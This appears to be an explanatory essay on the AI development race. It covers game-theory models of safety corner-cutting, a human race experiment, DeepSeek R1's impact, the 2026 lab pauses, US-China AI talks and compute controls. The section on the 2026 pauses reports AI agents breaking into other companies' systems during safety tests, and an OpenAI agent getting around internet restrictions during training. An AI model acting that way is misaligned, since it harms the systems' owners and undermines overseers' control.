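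The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

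Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With six teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/3, so the race ends in disaster two times out of three. No team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose one team lowers its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, and beating a rival is worth 1/3 to it, because the rival's AI would have worked a third of the time. The team therefore gains about 0.17 points. But it would have won one race in six anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point riskier, so it also loses about 0.17 points.

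The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Reducing hostility between teams usually makes the race safer and never makes it more dangerous. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest doing this through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.7% with six.

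The race is more dangerous when teams know one another's progress, because the leader can see how close the next team is. In a mathematical model of the race where all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (e = 1), it takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. AI developers have similar knowledge of one another's progress, since they publish test results and can try one another's models within hours of release.

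The model predicts who wins and how safely, but not when. If every team gives up the same amount of safety, none gains on the others, but all finish sooner if precautions slow the work. In the model, a disaster can happen only at the end of the race. In practice, an accident during development can stop work for weeks, in which case cutting corners may save no time.

### When pausing serves a country's own interest

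Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used a related model to argue that two countries could each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of losing control of its AI if it wins, or pauses and removes that risk. A safe victory is worth 1, but if the winner loses control, both countries lose C, which can be greater than 1. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success.

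Racing improves a country's chance of winning. How much it improves depends on technological uncertainty, σ, because effort counts for less when nobody knows what it takes to succeed. A country pauses, provided its rival does too, if:

C ≥ W ÷ r × (1 − exp(−r ÷ σ)) × q − 1

Here r is the risk from racing (0.15), W is the advantage of winning over losing safely, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. A similar formula gives the higher value of C at which a country would pause even while its rival raced. The table applies both formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. The lead of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 that a country gains by racing.

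| Country | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either country, when they are level | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Follower, behind by 0.2 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be three times as bad as a safe victory is good. If their countries are level, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If one is ahead by 0.2, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for level countries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a country that doubts anyone can win has less reason to take risks.

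The result reverses if governments think losing control would do less harm. At C = 1, two evenly matched countries both race, even if they agree on the size of the risk. Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium now but argue that fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He has also called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the model, these beliefs correspond to a high W and a low C, which lead to a race.

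The equations also understate the disadvantages of a pause. They include no penalty for waiting, and they assume that if both countries pause, one of them still wins eventually. These assumptions fit slow, careful development better than a ban. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

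### An experiment with 338 people

These models assume that people calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people actually do by analysing the choices of 338 online participants in 172 pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step, while Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average.

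The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, and companies that tied shared the prize. A winner then risked losing everything it had earned:

Risk of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants in the 90% group often chose Unsafe, even though it was a poor bet. In a nine-round race at that risk, a player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe would earn 121.6 units but keep them only one time in ten, for an average of about 12. Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each.

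Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before analysing the data. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, so they looked for other patterns.

The clearest effect was in how participants responded to each other. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out participants' first choices. The estimates show no such effect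 for participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival.

The experiment is only weak evidence about countries. Every participant had a rival, so it did not test whether people without one would have been more careful. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the company that took the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm everyone. Governments also have advisers, laws and months to negotiate. The tendency to copy a rival's risky move may apply more to the heads of AI companies, who make quick decisions and watch one another closely, but they have far more to lose than the participants did.

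### What DeepSeek R1 changed

The release of DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 tested how American developers react when a Chinese rival comes close. R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering, was about as good as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the new competitor and wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases".

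OpenAI's release dates show only a small effect. It released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced in December that it planned to do so by the end of January. The larger o3, which it had planned to release shortly afterwards, came out in April. OpenAI did soon let users see more of its models' reasoning, after R1 had shown its own in full. An earlier release is also weak evidence of faster research, because a company can release a finished model sooner without having trained it any faster.

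R1 may have hurried other Chinese companies more. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and claimed it was better than DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was based on. Few companies would launch a model that day without pressure from a competitor.

American policy changed before DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day of R1's release. The next day he presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, and on 23 January he ordered the work that led to the AI Action Plan. He did not call DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry until 27 January, when share prices fell. R1 then strengthened the case for these policies and for tighter export controls.

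### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers slowed down for a time. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training in September, OpenAI suspended most work in which its most capable models used tools and set no date for resuming it.

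Both companies paused without waiting for a promise from China. Close competition therefore does not always prevent developers from slowing down, at least after an accident that could lose them customers or lead to new laws. The August pauses were also short. If Chinese developers are six months behind and had kept working at full speed, a two-week pause would have shortened OpenAI's lead by about a thirteenth. The effect could be even smaller, because Chinese developers who distil American models have less to copy while the Americans pause. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and Anthropic was holding back some of its own work at the time.

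China mattered more in the argument over a longer slowdown. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could introduce on its own. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. The other two steps depend on competitors, and cooperation between countries also requires China's participation.

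Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw less need for a general slowdown. Rendall and colleagues report that in August he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried. As head of Scale AI he had warned Congress about Chinese spending on AI, but in a November 2026 essay he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to VOA, he called on researchers to leave the "default path". He did not propose a pause, but Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for one when she shared his essay.

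Trump refused to slow American companies down. He often cites China as a reason, but he also told Fox News that he opposed regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. He would probably have resisted strict limits even if China had no AI industry. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues more directly from the rivalry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his claim that attackers use dangerous Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead. By that reasoning, American companies should move faster when Chinese models improve, even if those models are also unsafe.

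Some people in China distrust American interest in AI safety. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected more American restrictions whatever the talks produced. The American rule on rented compute will have confirmed that expectation.

### What the United States and China have agreed

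The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start official talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said at the time that he wanted to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The first talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of the trade negotiations. The United States proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls.

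Later that week the two leaders agreed in Washington to set up a warning channel and continue the talks. In November Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

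Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), says only that Xi called for more communication about safety risks and wanted AI kept under human control. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other complied, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

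None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The talks could still affect the pace indirectly. An alert about an accident gives a rival a reason to be careful and reveals little about how advanced the sender's models are. An exchange of testing methods could reveal more, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals' progress usually increases the danger. But regular contact may reduce hostility, which lowers the danger.

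### Six centres and an agreement to slow down

An agreement between the United States and China alone on the pace of AI would cover most of the field, because they train nearly all frontier models and, by MUFG's estimates, have about 90% of frontier AI compute. If both stopped adding compute and the other countries' compute kept doubling every seven months, those countries would need almost two years to reach today's world total. They would also need American processors, so the US government could stop them much earlier.

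The EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan matter more as suppliers. Officials cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that existing measurements of those capabilities are imprecise. Advanced processors are easier to count because only a few companies make them and the memory they use. A limit on new processors would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on model capabilities.

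Such a limit would not affect the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that already exist. To control how developers use those, inspectors would need access to data centres and information about the data centres' customers. The rule on rented compute already makes suppliers ask for some of that information. But inspectors could miss many processors. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so the governments would have to lower any limit over time.

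Control of chips would also help enforce an agreement mainly against China. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could cut off supplies to China if it broke the agreement, but the other four would be very unlikely to cut off American companies. China could threaten to withhold rare earths, though chipmakers with stocks could keep working for some time. Chinese leaders would therefore probably want inspections inside American data centres, which the US government and the companies would find hard to accept.

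The suppliers' power over China will also shrink if Chinese companies learn to make advanced chips themselves. Bessent told CNBC that these companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors because China was developing its own, and that he thought China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, control of chips could help the two governments enforce an agreement for some years, but so far they have left chips out of their AI talks.
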